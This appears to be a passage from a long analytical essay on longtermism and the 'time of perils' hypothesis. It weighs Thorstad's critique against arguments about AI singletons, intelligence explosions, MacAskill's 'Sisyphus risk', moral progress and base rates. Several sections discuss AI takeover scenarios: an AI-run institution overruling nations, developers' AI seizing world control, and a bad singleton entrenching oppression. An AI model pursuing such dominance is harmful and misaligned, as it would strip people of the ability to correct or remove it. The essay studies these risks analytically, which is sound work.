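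Shulman's idea of AI police might not require a world government. Suppose two rival powers want to ban weapons that could destroy civilisation, but each fears that the other will cheat or that a later government will abandon the treaty. If both could inspect an AI system and confirm that it would enforce the ban on both sides, neither would have to trust the other. They could keep their own laws and keep competing in other ways. But the system would have to be strong enough to overrule either of them, so it would be the highest power in the world on this one matter.

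*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, makes the most detailed case that such an arrangement could last. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. The paper argues that an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

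Human institutions change partly because their leaders die and their successors have other ideas. Holden Karnofsky makes this point on his blog Cold Takes when discussing why past rulers could not lock in their preferences permanently. AI systems don't have to age. People could store exact copies in many places, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. They could also ask an unchanged early copy whether a new policy fitted the institution's original goals, much as a country could consult the people who wrote its constitution if they were still alive.

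An AI's goals may not be stored in one place that engineers can protect. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and new experiences can shift them. If AI is similar, its goals may drift as it learns. Comparing copies would catch drift in a few of them, but not a flaw they all shared. More copies wouldn't help with such a flaw, just as more space settlements wouldn't help with a risk that all the settlements face.

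Suppressing every other danger may also be difficult. In his report for Rethink Priorities, Bernard points out that attackers may have the advantage in biology even after advanced AI arrives. The AI would then have to stop anyone from using biological weapons, which might take more surveillance than people would accept. Developers might have to limit an AI's abilities in order to keep it aligned, which might leave it too weak to suppress the other dangers. AI could also speed up arms races and so make a great-power war harder to prevent.

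### What Thorstad argues about AI

Thorstad has not refuted this argument and does not claim to. He sets it aside in a footnote to his 2023 paper, and in the abstract of the 2022 forum version he limits his conclusion to arguments "which do not appeal to AI". When readers raised the subject in the comments, he said he was happy for them to read him as leaving the question open. He thought that debates about AI would take much longer to settle, and that the longtermist case might end up depending largely on views about AI.

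He has, however, argued separately against one version of the first step, the singularity hypothesis. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) defines this as the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs very strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

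Good ideas usually become harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, so companies had to spend much more labour and money to keep up that pace. Thorstad expects AI researchers to meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

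A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If nine tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the process becomes only ten times as fast. Physical limits are another obstacle, since better AI may need new factories and power stations, and transistors are already close to the size of atoms.

More computing power doesn't bring a proportional gain in intelligence. Exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear gains in chess, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

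Thorstad then examines two arguments for the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that more intelligent designers will build proportionally more intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, designed a computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing can't show that the pattern will continue after researchers have made the easy discoveries.

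Bostrom's argument uses a simple equation:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty

Suppose AI does the design work, so that design effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If the difficulty of improving the AI stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that difficulty falls in proportion to 1/I, which makes the rate of improvement proportional to I². Thorstad objects that the history of computer chips suggests difficulty rises instead, since each improvement took more effort than the last.

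These are good objections to Bostrom's model, but progress can accelerate even if ideas become harder to find. Better AI also adds to the research effort, and the question is which effect is stronger. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a measure of this from economics. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, λ the strength with which extra research effort speeds up progress, and β the rate at which ideas become harder to find. The growth rate of A is then proportional to:

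A^λ / A^β = A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency makes growth about 15% faster. With the values swapped, each doubling makes it about 13% slower. For the most advanced AI, r is hard to estimate well. In a survey that Google DeepMind cites, the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

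### What the evidence from 2026 supports

According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), self-improving AI has moved from philosophical speculation to an active research priority. There is now some direct evidence about its speed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied internal data from the AI company Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

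Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company credited its latest above-trend model to more computing power and investment. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

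METR's finding counts against the idea that harder problems will stop AI from speeding up its own development, since AI already seems to have done this at one leading company. But it doesn't show that the pace will keep rising while AI improves by many orders of magnitude. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations may not lead to sustained acceleration. A big improvement in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner, and each new system may take more work to check.

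But the argument that AI will end the danger requires AI capable enough to suppress the other dangers, which could arrive through decades of steady progress without an intelligence explosion. Even if the pace of progress doubled just once and stayed there, an advance that was twenty years away would arrive within ten. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad complained that people now defend a "weak singularity hypothesis", without accelerating growth or AI far beyond human level, as if nobody had ever meant anything stronger. He called it an entirely different claim that needs a separate discussion. He is right, but the claim that matters for the time of perils is closer to the weak one.

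Thorstad points out that slower growth would give competitors time to catch up and everyone else time to react, making it harder for a single AI to dominate the world. A benign AI trying to do so would face the same obstacles, so his argument weakens part of the case that AI will save us as well as part of the case that it is very dangerous. It has no bearing on the risk from engineered pandemics.

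The speed of progress is weak evidence about whether the AI will be aligned, whether it could suppress every other danger or whether that protection would last. Faster progress may make alignment less likely, because developers have less time to test each system before they build the next. METR's evidence therefore supports only the claim that very capable AI will arrive soon.

### Whether superintelligence is a single trial

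A week after his post on space settlement, Rendall published a broader reply to Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism*. He argues that the arrival of superintelligence is a transition risk, and that treating it as a danger that returns every century exaggerates the chance of catastrophe. He quotes the economist Talbot Page, who wrote of some risks that "there is only one 'trial.'" Superintelligence may be impossible, in which case it poses no danger. If it is possible and humanity survives its arrival, the danger may be over. A benign singleton might then neutralise other existential risks.

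In an online discussion, another defender of this view compared the danger to putting up a sail on a boat. Suppose this carries a 50% risk of falling overboard, there is no other danger, and nobody knows when the crew will try. If they haven't tried in the past century, one rule for estimating the timing gives a one in three chance that they will try in the next, and so a 17% risk of disaster. The same rule gives a one in six chance that they still won't have tried after ten more centuries. The average risk per century falls slowly, with no particular date when the danger ends, but the crew still has a 50% chance of a long and safe voyage.

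If most of the risk comes from one event, delaying that event doesn't add to the risk, although other disasters may happen in the meantime. This is a useful correction to Thorstad's model, in which a long perilous period makes survival very unlikely.

The other participant in the discussion replied that the invention of nuclear weapons was also a transition, and that humanity survived it but the weapons have been a danger ever since. AI could follow the same pattern. Rendall himself says that some risk might persist unless a benign superintelligence gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors. His claim that there is only one trial therefore depends on something like a singleton, and isn't a separate reason to expect safety.

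The claim faces three more specific problems. The first is that people will probably build many generations of superintelligence. If each of ten generations carried an independent 10% risk, humanity would have a 35% chance of surviving them all. If the risk started at 10% but halved with each generation, the chance of survival would be about 81%, even if the generations never ended. Aligned AI could plausibly reduce the risk this way by helping people test its successors. But if each new system is harder to understand than the last, the risk may not fall.

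Competition among many developers also raises the risk. If twenty developers each had an independent 2% chance of building an AI that took over the world, the chance that at least one did so would be 33%. In practice these risks would overlap, since developers use similar methods and might all succeed or fail together. A group of aligned AIs might also be able to contain a single misaligned one. Bernard notes that nobody knows how capable an aligned AI would have to be to do this, or what freedoms people would have to give up to be protected.

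The third problem is misuse. An AI that does what its operators intend will help those who intend harm, and solving the technical problem of alignment could make it more useful to them. Bernard's examples include terrorists and people who use AI to take a larger share of the world's wealth without adding to it. This is a state risk, because it lasts as long as dangerous people can get hold of such systems. To remove it, developers would have to build AI that refuses harmful orders or permanently prevent dangerous people from controlling it.

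### Having to pass through the danger again

The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, argued in December 2025 that even if superintelligence arrives safely, a later disaster could destroy it and force humanity to start again. He defines a catastrophic setback as a disaster that returns civilisation to the technology of at least a hundred years earlier. He thinks humanity would very probably recover from one, but would then have to build advanced AI and face the alignment problem again. MacAskill calls this additional danger "Sisyphus risk", after the figure in Greek myth who must push a boulder uphill over and over.

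Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe each time humanity passes through the time of perils. If humanity avoids catastrophe, let q be the chance of a later setback that returns it to the start. Otherwise it reaches lasting safety. The eventual chance of catastrophe, E, is the chance that it happens on this passage plus the chance that a setback leads to another passage with the same eventual risk:

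E = p + (1 − p)qE

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

If p and q are both 10%, this gives 0.1/0.91, or about 11%. The formula gives these results for other values:

| Risk on each passage (p) | q = 10% | q = 25% | q = 50% | q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 6.6% | 9.5% | 34% |
| 10% | 11% | 13% | 18% | 53% |
| 20% | 22% | 25% | 33% | 71% |

Setbacks add little to the total risk unless they are quite likely. With p and q at 10%, humanity has an 89% chance of eventually reaching lasting safety, so the model gives Thorstad little support. The model also assumes that lasting safety is possible and that humanity will reach it if it avoids both catastrophes and setbacks.

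The model matters more for deciding which dangers to work on. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%. MacAskill supposes that there is also a 5% chance of a nuclear war that causes a setback after superintelligence arrives, and that the second passage carries a 10% risk. This adds 0.5 percentage points, which makes nuclear war six times as important as Ord's figure suggests. Pandemics become more important too, because even a very bad one would probably miss some remote islanders and submarine crews, so it could destroy civilisation without killing everyone.

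MacAskill suspects that the second passage would be more dangerous than the first, because he thinks today's society is likely to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. If the risk is 5% now but would be 20% the second time, a 10% chance of a setback adds about two percentage points to the total risk.

Survival may also be evidence that the danger was smaller than people feared. One reader compared a fair coin, which can land badly on the second toss even if the first went well, with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, where one toss shows how all the others will land. MacAskill agreed that this was a good point. If failure were likewise either certain or impossible, surviving once would prove that a second passage was safe. In less extreme cases, survival lowers the estimated risk by less. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy, with no risk, or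 hard, with a 20% risk on each passage. The first passage then carries a 10% risk and the second about 9%, because surviving makes it more likely that alignment is easy.

Much also depends on what the survivors would know. MacAskill thinks they would probably lose most of today's knowledge about alignment. Some solid-state drives may start losing data after a few years without power, and a collapse that killed more than 90% of people would kill most of the few researchers who understand the subject. He suggests storing the main findings on paper, microfilm or etched metal.

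Several readers were more hopeful. One noted that digital files are easy to copy from one device to another, so they could survive. Another reader thought superintelligent AI could probably keep itself running after a disaster, at first on existing hardware. A third expected people to rediscover alignment methods as they rediscovered AI, because the two use similar techniques. This last point matters most because it would apply even if every record disappeared. But it assumes that the methods that make AI more capable also keep it aligned, which nobody has shown for superintelligence.

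### When humanity would be secure

MacAskill also gives reasons to doubt that superintelligence would quickly make the world safe. Several groups might control superintelligent systems, and the governments behind them might still be rivals. AI could improve surveillance for new pathogens but also make biological weapons cheaper. It could give armies autonomous weapons that escalate crises faster. He writes that everyone might eventually trust an aligned AI to override national governments, but that the decades before then would leave plenty of time for very large mistakes.

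One reader noticed that MacAskill had used two different end points for the first passage. He mostly discussed disasters after the arrival of AGI, but his model ended that passage only with stable, aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global governance. The reader said that this second point was much harder to reach, and that the arguments for disasters after it were much weaker. MacAskill accepted the correction. He said that the first passage should end when people have solved alignment even for superintelligence, which he expected to happen before the world had good governance. The reader asked why he expected that order, since either could come first and each would help with the other.

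The meaning of q depends on where the passage ends. If it ends when alignment is solved, q includes every war and pandemic that could strike a divided world, and it might be large. If it ends only once there is good governance too, q is small almost by definition, but p has to include all the dangers before then. An optimist who takes a low p from the first definition and a low q from the second leaves out the dangers between solving alignment and achieving good governance.

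A long delay between aligned AI and good governance could undo much of the benefit of alignment. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of getting through the arrival of superintelligence, but good governance takes another three centuries and existential risk from everything else stays at one in fifteen per century. The chance of reaching security is then about 73%. If good governance took thirty centuries, the chance would be about 11%. For the time of perils hypothesis to hold, the other risks must also fall within a few centuries of solving alignment.

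### The danger of a single power

MacAskill thinks the risk of setbacks modestly favors concentrating power. If one widely trusted coalition controlled the leading AI and most of the world's military force, fewer groups could start a global war, so q would be lower. But one reader warned that trying to concentrate power this way could cause a catastrophe. If one country seemed about to build AI that would let it control the future, other nuclear powers might attack first, even if they expected that country to rule kindly.

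If a singleton did form, it might be a bad one. Bostrom writes that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." Today, a country with ruinous policies may fall behind its competitors, lose its people to emigration or copy its more successful neighbours. None of this can happen if there are no other countries. The surveillance that lets a singleton prevent attacks would also let it prevent rebellions, perhaps for ever. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could guard against stagnation by keeping a variety of societies within it, but a bad one would have no reason to do so.

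A bad singleton could arise without a coup. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) explores an unlikely but extreme case in which AGI concentrates the world economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions. An AI perfectly aligned with its owners could enforce the resulting order, which would be an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever change it.

The simple model of value used earlier understates this risk. Suppose a divided world would face a 1% risk per century indefinitely, making its future worth 99v. A good singleton would lower the risk to 0.01%, making the future worth 9,999v. If a bad singleton's future were worth nothing, creating a singleton would have the higher expected value even with a 90% chance that it turned out bad, since a 10% chance of 9,999v is worth about 1,000v. But a future of permanent oppression could be worse than no future. If a century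 under a bad singleton were as bad as a century under a good one is good, a singleton would need slightly more than a 50% chance of turning out good to be worth creating.

A divided world can also create a singleton later, whereas a bad singleton may be impossible to undo. Suppose a singleton created now has a 50% chance of being good, and another century of preparation would raise that chance to 55%. If existential risk is 1% per century, waiting is worthwhile because it raises the overall chance of a good outcome to about 54%. If the risk is 20%, waiting lowers the overall chance to 44%, and would be worthwhile only if preparation raised the chance of the singleton being good above 62.5%. People who think the present is very dangerous therefore have more reason to hand over power quickly, before anyone knows whether those receiving it will use it well.

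## Whether moral progress and wiser institutions would lower risk

If people and their existing institutions became much better at handling danger, humanity wouldn't have to risk relying on a single ruler. Sagan thought humanity's power was growing faster than its wisdom, and that the danger would last until its wisdom caught up.

Bostrom's version is more modest. *High risk, low reward* quotes his 2014 remark that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century. Prejudice would recede, and people would get used to thinking about probabilities and global risks. Thorstad points out that Bostrom attributes this hope to an optimist and doesn't suggest that even the optimist thinks it would be enough to end the danger.

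Ord's version is about humanity as a whole. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord (2020) notes that a typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old. He compares humanity to an adolescent whose strength is growing faster than its judgement and who has no guardian. To grow up, humanity needs what he calls civilizational virtues, such as prudence, patience and unity. A civilisation could in principle become more patient even if its average member did not.

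Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, argues that a group can have virtues its members lack. Scientists are often biased, but the scientific community slowly corrects their mistakes. Sandberg doubts that humanity can yet act as a single agent, since it has no institution with enough control over rival states. But he rejects the view that history follows patterns nobody can change, because small groups have founded institutions that reshaped the world, such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which were set up at the 1944 Bretton Woods meeting. This is a good reply to fatalism, but small groups can also raise risk, as they did when they started the nuclear arms race.

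### Ord's route to existential security

Ord doesn't predict that humanity will become wise. The blog post *Ord on the precipice that faces us* quotes him as saying that wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". He thinks that over the next few centuries humanity will either act decisively to protect itself or very probably lose its future.

He does say something about how risk could fall. *What is existential security*, a forum post made up mostly of quotations from *The Precipice*, includes his proposal that humanity treat risk as a budget to spread over its whole future. A constant risk of 1% per century would use up the budget, because humanity would last only about a hundred more centuries on average. But if risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be:

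(1 − 1%) × (1 − 0.9%) × (1 − 0.81%) × … ≈ 90.5%

Ord thinks a continual fall in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds, because some work lowers risk in many centuries at once. His examples are research on existential risk, institutions that manage it, and greater prudence and patience. He adds that new dangers may eventually stop appearing.

Ord's example starts after most of the danger has gone. If risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth every century, it would take about 28 centuries to reach 1%, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely would be only 12%. If risk halved every century instead, the chance would be 65%.

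Even the slow fall could make reducing risk now enormously valuable, provided the fall never stopped. If humanity had a 12% chance of surviving the billion years that Earth may remain habitable, and every century had the same value, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 30,000 centuries like ours. If risk stopped falling at 1% per century, the cut would be worth about half a century. So a slow growth in wisdom might be enough for the longtermist, but only if it continued for far longer than any institution has lasted.

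Ord also hopes for a "Long Reflection", in which humanity takes time to decide what kind of future it wants. In the passage quoted in the blog essay *For A Deep Reflection*, this happens only after humanity has reached existential security, so wisdom gained during the reflection can't explain how humanity becomes safe. Sandberg makes a similar point when he says that virtue isn't "just a luxury for leisure civilizations".

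The two stages may also be hard to separate. The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* raises the possibility that it makes no sense to put one before the other. For instance, a world government strong enough to end existential risk might settle many questions that the reflection was supposed to leave open. The economist Robin Hanson's *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) cites proposed lengths from centuries to perhaps a million years. During a reflection that long, someone would have to stop impatient groups from leaving to settle the stars, and doing so would take much of the power whose use the reflection was supposed to decide.

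### Thorstad's objection and the unity test

Thorstad mainly objects that Sagan and Ord say little about what becoming wise involves, why to expect a dramatic gain in wisdom, or how that gain would make risk fall quickly and far. He finds it plausible that less prejudice and more thought about the future would make people take existential risk more seriously. But he considers these trends moderate and familiar, and sees no reason to expect them to reduce risk a thousandfold. Ord's examples of work that lowers risk in many centuries partly explain how greater wisdom could reduce risk, but not why humanity would do enough of that work.

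Thorstad then tests two of the virtues, starting with unity. If humanity united, those in charge would look after everyone instead of only their own country's people. Thorstad says many countries have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting them would multiply the number of people each government serves by at most twenty. Reducing risk would then matter at most twenty times as much to those in charge, far less than the pessimist needs.

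In fact, only India and China have more than 5% of the world's people. The factor is about 24 for the United States and more than 100 for Britain. The argument from unity still fails with this correction, because even a hundredfold fall in risk would be far too small.

But Thorstad's calculation measures the incentive to reduce risk, and risk need not fall in proportion to the incentive. Suppose unity led governments to put twenty times as much effort into safety, starting from a risk of 20% per century. The result depends on how risk responds to effort:

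| How risk responds to effort | Risk after a twentyfold increase |
|---|---|
| Weakly, as in Aschenbrenner's main simulation (β = 0.3) | 8% |
| In inverse proportion | 1% |
| Each added unit of effort, equal to the original effort, halves the risk | 0.00004% |

A reader of Thorstad's forum post suggested something like the last row, without applying it to unity. The reader wrote that in computing, each extra unit of resources can roughly halve the chance of an error. Thorstad replied that the fall in risk has to be both fast and lasting, and that anyone who expects this needs to explain why. Nobody can repeatedly test a civilisation under the conditions it will face, as engineers can with a computer, and attackers may adapt to each new defence.

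Unity can also remove a danger without making anyone care more about it. If two powers are building a weapon only because each fears the other, a ban both can verify might almost end the danger, even though each government still serves only its own people. In the earlier example based on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, replacing twenty selfish countries with a single planner raised the chance of lasting survival from about 2% to 65%.

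One such agreement would not be enough, though, because cutting total risk more than twentyfold means removing more than 95% of it. By Ord's figures, removing all the risk from AI would cut the total by a factor of only two and a half, so a united humanity would need several successful agreements. Even a huge incentive to reduce the risk might achieve very little if some invention allowed no defence.

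This is an analysis of Thorstad's argument rather than an established criticism of it. The nearest published reply is Jebari and Adler's *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025). They argue from several theories of international relations that humanity, if it doesn't go extinct first, will probably come under a world system of governance, meaning institutions and norms that settle disputes, build trust and reduce competition for security between great powers. They expect such a system to greatly reduce extinction risk, including the risk from new technologies.

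Jebari and Adler give a reason to expect unity, and they expect it to lower risk by changing how states treat each other, an effect Thorstad's calculation leaves out. But the time of perils hypothesis requires unity within a few centuries, and "likely to be unified" could be true even if unity takes much longer. Dangers that don't come from rivalry between states, such as a small group with a homemade virus, would also need separate measures.

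### The Montreal Protocol

Sandberg lists the Montreal Protocol among the few mechanisms that have achieved global change. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol in 1987, agreeing at first only to halve their use of the main CFCs. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, they agreed to phase them out completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

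Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol. This roughly hundredfold reduction did not require any government to serve a hundred times as many people. A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Monitoring also exposed cheating under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018, researchers reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years despite the ban. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. Governments also amended the protocol in 2016 to cover hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

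Ozone depletion was unusually easy to control. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were affordable, and CFCs gave no country a military advantage. American officials also expected the United States to gain far more than it paid. AI and biotechnology could bring large commercial and military benefits, so governments have much stronger reasons to evade a ban.

The protocol has also lasted only about four decades, and ozone loss may never have threatened human survival. The protocol is good evidence that institutions can learn from a danger and correct their mistakes, but very weak evidence that they will keep doing so for thousands of years.

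### How patient voters would have to be

Thorstad's second test is patience. Some governments have appointed commissioners to protect future generations, and citizens' assemblies can represent people not yet born. Thorstad accepts that such reforms help, for instance by directing more attention to climate change. But the pessimist needs people to make great sacrifices largely for the distant future, and Thorstad suspects that voters would reject a government much more patient than they are.

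People seem very impatient. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. At that rate, a benefit ten years away counts for about 6% as much as the same benefit now. Models of whole economies typically use a rate of about 5% a year, but even then a benefit a century away counts for less than 1% as much as the same benefit now.

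The risk of extinction gives people little further reason to neglect the future. In Growiec and Prettner's model, if a family line stays the same size and values its descendants' lives as much as its own, it discounts the future only at the rate of extinction risk. Even if that risk is 20% per century, a benefit a century away keeps 80% of its value. Their paradox, in which a greater risk weakens the incentive to prevent it, is therefore a much smaller obstacle than ordinary impatience.

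Impatient voters also have selfish reasons to want safety while risk is high. At 20% per century, someone who would otherwise live another 40 years has about an 8.5% chance of dying in an existential catastrophe, if every such catastrophe kills everyone. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. On that basis, removing all existential risk for a year would be worth the following to an American who cared only about their own survival:

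| Existential risk per century | Value of removing it for a year |
|---|---|
| 20% | $22,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 |
| 0.01% | $10 |
| One in a million | 10 cents |

Self-interest could therefore justify enormous spending at first, but very little once risk was as low as longtermists need. At one in a million per century, eliminating a year's risk would be worth about $34 million to the whole United States, less than many small public buildings cost. If safety required costly surveillance or giving up profitable technologies, selfish voters would probably stop supporting it long before risk fell that low. Thorstad's patience test is a weak objection to the claim that risk will fall from 20% to 1%, but a much stronger one to the claim that it will fall to one in a million and stay there.

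A society could avoid the problem if safety became cheap, or if a constitution or AI-enforced treaty stopped later voters from abandoning safety. People would still need to be patient, but only until one of these was in place.

### Whether moral progress lasts

Humanity may become more patient or more concerned for strangers. The strongest argument for this is that people's attitudes have already changed a great deal. Slavery was legal and widely accepted for most of recorded history, and now it is illegal almost everywhere. The argument about risk requires only that people acquire attitudes that make catastrophe less likely, and keep them. It doesn't depend on whether such changes bring people closer to moral truths, which some philosophers doubt exist.

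In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that moral progress is real. They focus mainly on people's growing concern for those outside their own group, but they also recognise other kinds of progress, such as obeying sound moral rules more reliably and giving up mistaken ones. Progress of one kind doesn't guarantee progress of another. In the first half of the twentieth century, many countries gave women the vote, and some of them later built nuclear weapons.

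Buchanan and Powell also think moral progress is fragile. In their view, people can develop inclusive or exclusive moral attitudes, depending on their surroundings. People tend to include outsiders when they are fairly safe and prosperous and have institutions that make cooperation work. They tend to exclude outsiders when they face infectious disease, scarce resources or hostile groups, or believe they do.

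If this is right, moral progress could fail when humanity most needs it. A severe pandemic or a war would create the conditions in which people turn against outsiders, and a government that had shared its safety research for a century might start hiding it. People and institutions would have to stay wise through almost every crisis, because even a rare return of danger can keep the average risk too high.

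Institutions such as courts, treaties and independent inspectors can partly protect against this, because they may keep working through a few bad years, even while public opinion turns against them. Societies also learn from disasters they survive, but they can't learn this way from an existential catastrophe.

### Better values and better control

Even a large and lasting improvement in values might not make the world safe. In the earlier example, a million groups each had a one in a million chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe. If moral progress made 99% of them harmless, the other 10,000 together would still have a 63% chance of causing one within a century. Raising average wisdom isn't enough when one unwise group can destroy everyone, so people would also need ways to stop that group.

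Smallpox shows that good intentions do not ensure good control. Ord cites its eradication as an example of what humanity can achieve by working together. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, but the next year the virus killed a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who had probably caught it from a university laboratory. The Soviet Union, which had proposed the worldwide eradication campaign in 1958, also developed smallpox as a weapon.

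Good control doesn't require good values either. Sandberg notes that a totalitarian state can be peaceful, and so can a world where countries avoid war only because they fear nuclear retaliation.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) is a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse. It separates surviving from flourishing, which means achieving a good future given survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but its future if it survives would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making the future as good as possible, at the same chance of survival, would add 72%, or 36 times as much.

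MacAskill and Moorhouse think later generations probably won't converge on the values needed for a nearly ideal future. For such a future, most people would have to find the right moral view and be motivated to act on it, or the few who did would have to get much of what they wanted by compromising with everyone else.

This objection to a fall in extinction risk is weaker than it may seem. People with very different values can agree that they don't want to die, and MacAskill says that most people already care much more about avoiding near-term catastrophe than about long-term flourishing. Converging on good values matters more for avoiding existential catastrophes that humanity survives, which a secure civilisation with bad values could cause.

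MacAskill also mentions another reason that wisdom matters, which comes from Trammell. A world that needs saving is more likely than others to be badly coordinated, and so to remain vulnerable later. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be wise, with a 5% risk this century and almost none afterwards, or reckless, with a 35% risk in every century. A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth in either case is seven times as likely to prevent a catastrophe if humanity is reckless as if it is wise.

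Only one in eight of the futures it saves would therefore be long, compared with half if wisdom had no effect on today's risk. In the other seven, humanity would last only about two more centuries on average. If wisdom ends the time of perils, longtermists should put less weight on getting humanity through a single crisis and more on making it wiser.

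## What base rates say about future risk

None of the proposed causes of a fall in risk is certain to work, so it matters how likely a fall is before anyone considers a particular cause. Philosophers call this starting probability a prior. People often take their priors from base rates, which measure how often similar things have happened. Only very strong arguments could make the time of perils hypothesis probable if its prior is very low, but much weaker arguments would be enough if a fall is about as likely as lasting danger to begin with.

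### Four paths of risk

Thorstad argued for a very low prior in the comments on his 2022 forum post. He pointed out that few quantities in nature stay moderate for a long time, rise, and then drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. He thought that people who had heard no reason to expect the drop would probably put the chance that existential risk would follow this pattern below one in a million, and perhaps below one in a billion.

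A reader replied that the alternatives are surprising too, and listed four possible paths:

1. Always low: risk has never been high and isn't high now, so estimates like Ord's are wrong.
2. Always high: risk has been high throughout human history, and humanity has been lucky.
3. A permanent step up: risk was low, has become high, and will stay high until humanity dies out.
4. A temporary peak: risk was low, has become high, and will become low again.

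Pessimists think existential risk is high now, but they can't plausibly say it was always high. At 20% per century, humanity would have had about a one in 10^290 chance of surviving the roughly 3,000 centuries since our species appeared. That leaves either a permanent step up in risk or a temporary peak. In both cases, risk has jumped from very low to very high in about a century, and the reader thought this jump was most of what makes the peak surprising. The reader would therefore want strong arguments for a permanent step before giving the peak less than a 10% chance.

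A second reader objected that the longtermist needs the peak to be short and the risk after it to be very low. Many simple patterns also suggest lasting danger. If risk follows a rising trend, it will keep rising. If it oscillates, the long calm of the past suggests that the oscillation is slow, so the dangerous phase will probably be long too. If big changes are rare, the present level will probably last. The first reader admitted overlooking oscillation, and now thought that priors alone might justify a figure between 10% and 0.1%.

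A simple calculation gives a figure at the bottom of that range. If big changes in risk come at random, and there has been one in the past 3,000 centuries, the chance of another in the next three centuries is about one in 1,000. That is still at least a thousand times higher than Thorstad's figures. If big changes are that rare, a fall in risk would also probably last for thousands of centuries. But technology is changing much faster now than it did for most of those 3,000 centuries, so big changes in either direction may come much sooner. The second reader saw little value in the whole exercise because technology drives the risk and these priors ignore it.

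The first reader also compared humanity to a person whose chance of dying jumps from one in 10,000 to one in five, for example from an infection, a gunshot or Russian roulette. Survivors usually return to roughly their old level of risk, and almost nobody faces a one in four chance of death repeatedly. The comparison supports the idea that risk will peak and then fall, but it also suggests that survivors rarely become much safer than before. By Ord's figures, humanity's old level of risk was about one in 10,000 per century, and Shulman's estimate for a robust future is a hundred times lower. Another participant doubted that the comparison suits risks driven by technology. The doubt seems justified, since the knowledge of how to make a weapon doesn't pass like an infection.

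### Laplace's rule

A record of survival can be turned into a forecast with a rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that a catastrophe could have happened in each of n periods but never did. The rule gives these chances:

Chance of a catastrophe in the next period = 1/(n + 2)

Chance of surviving the next m periods = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

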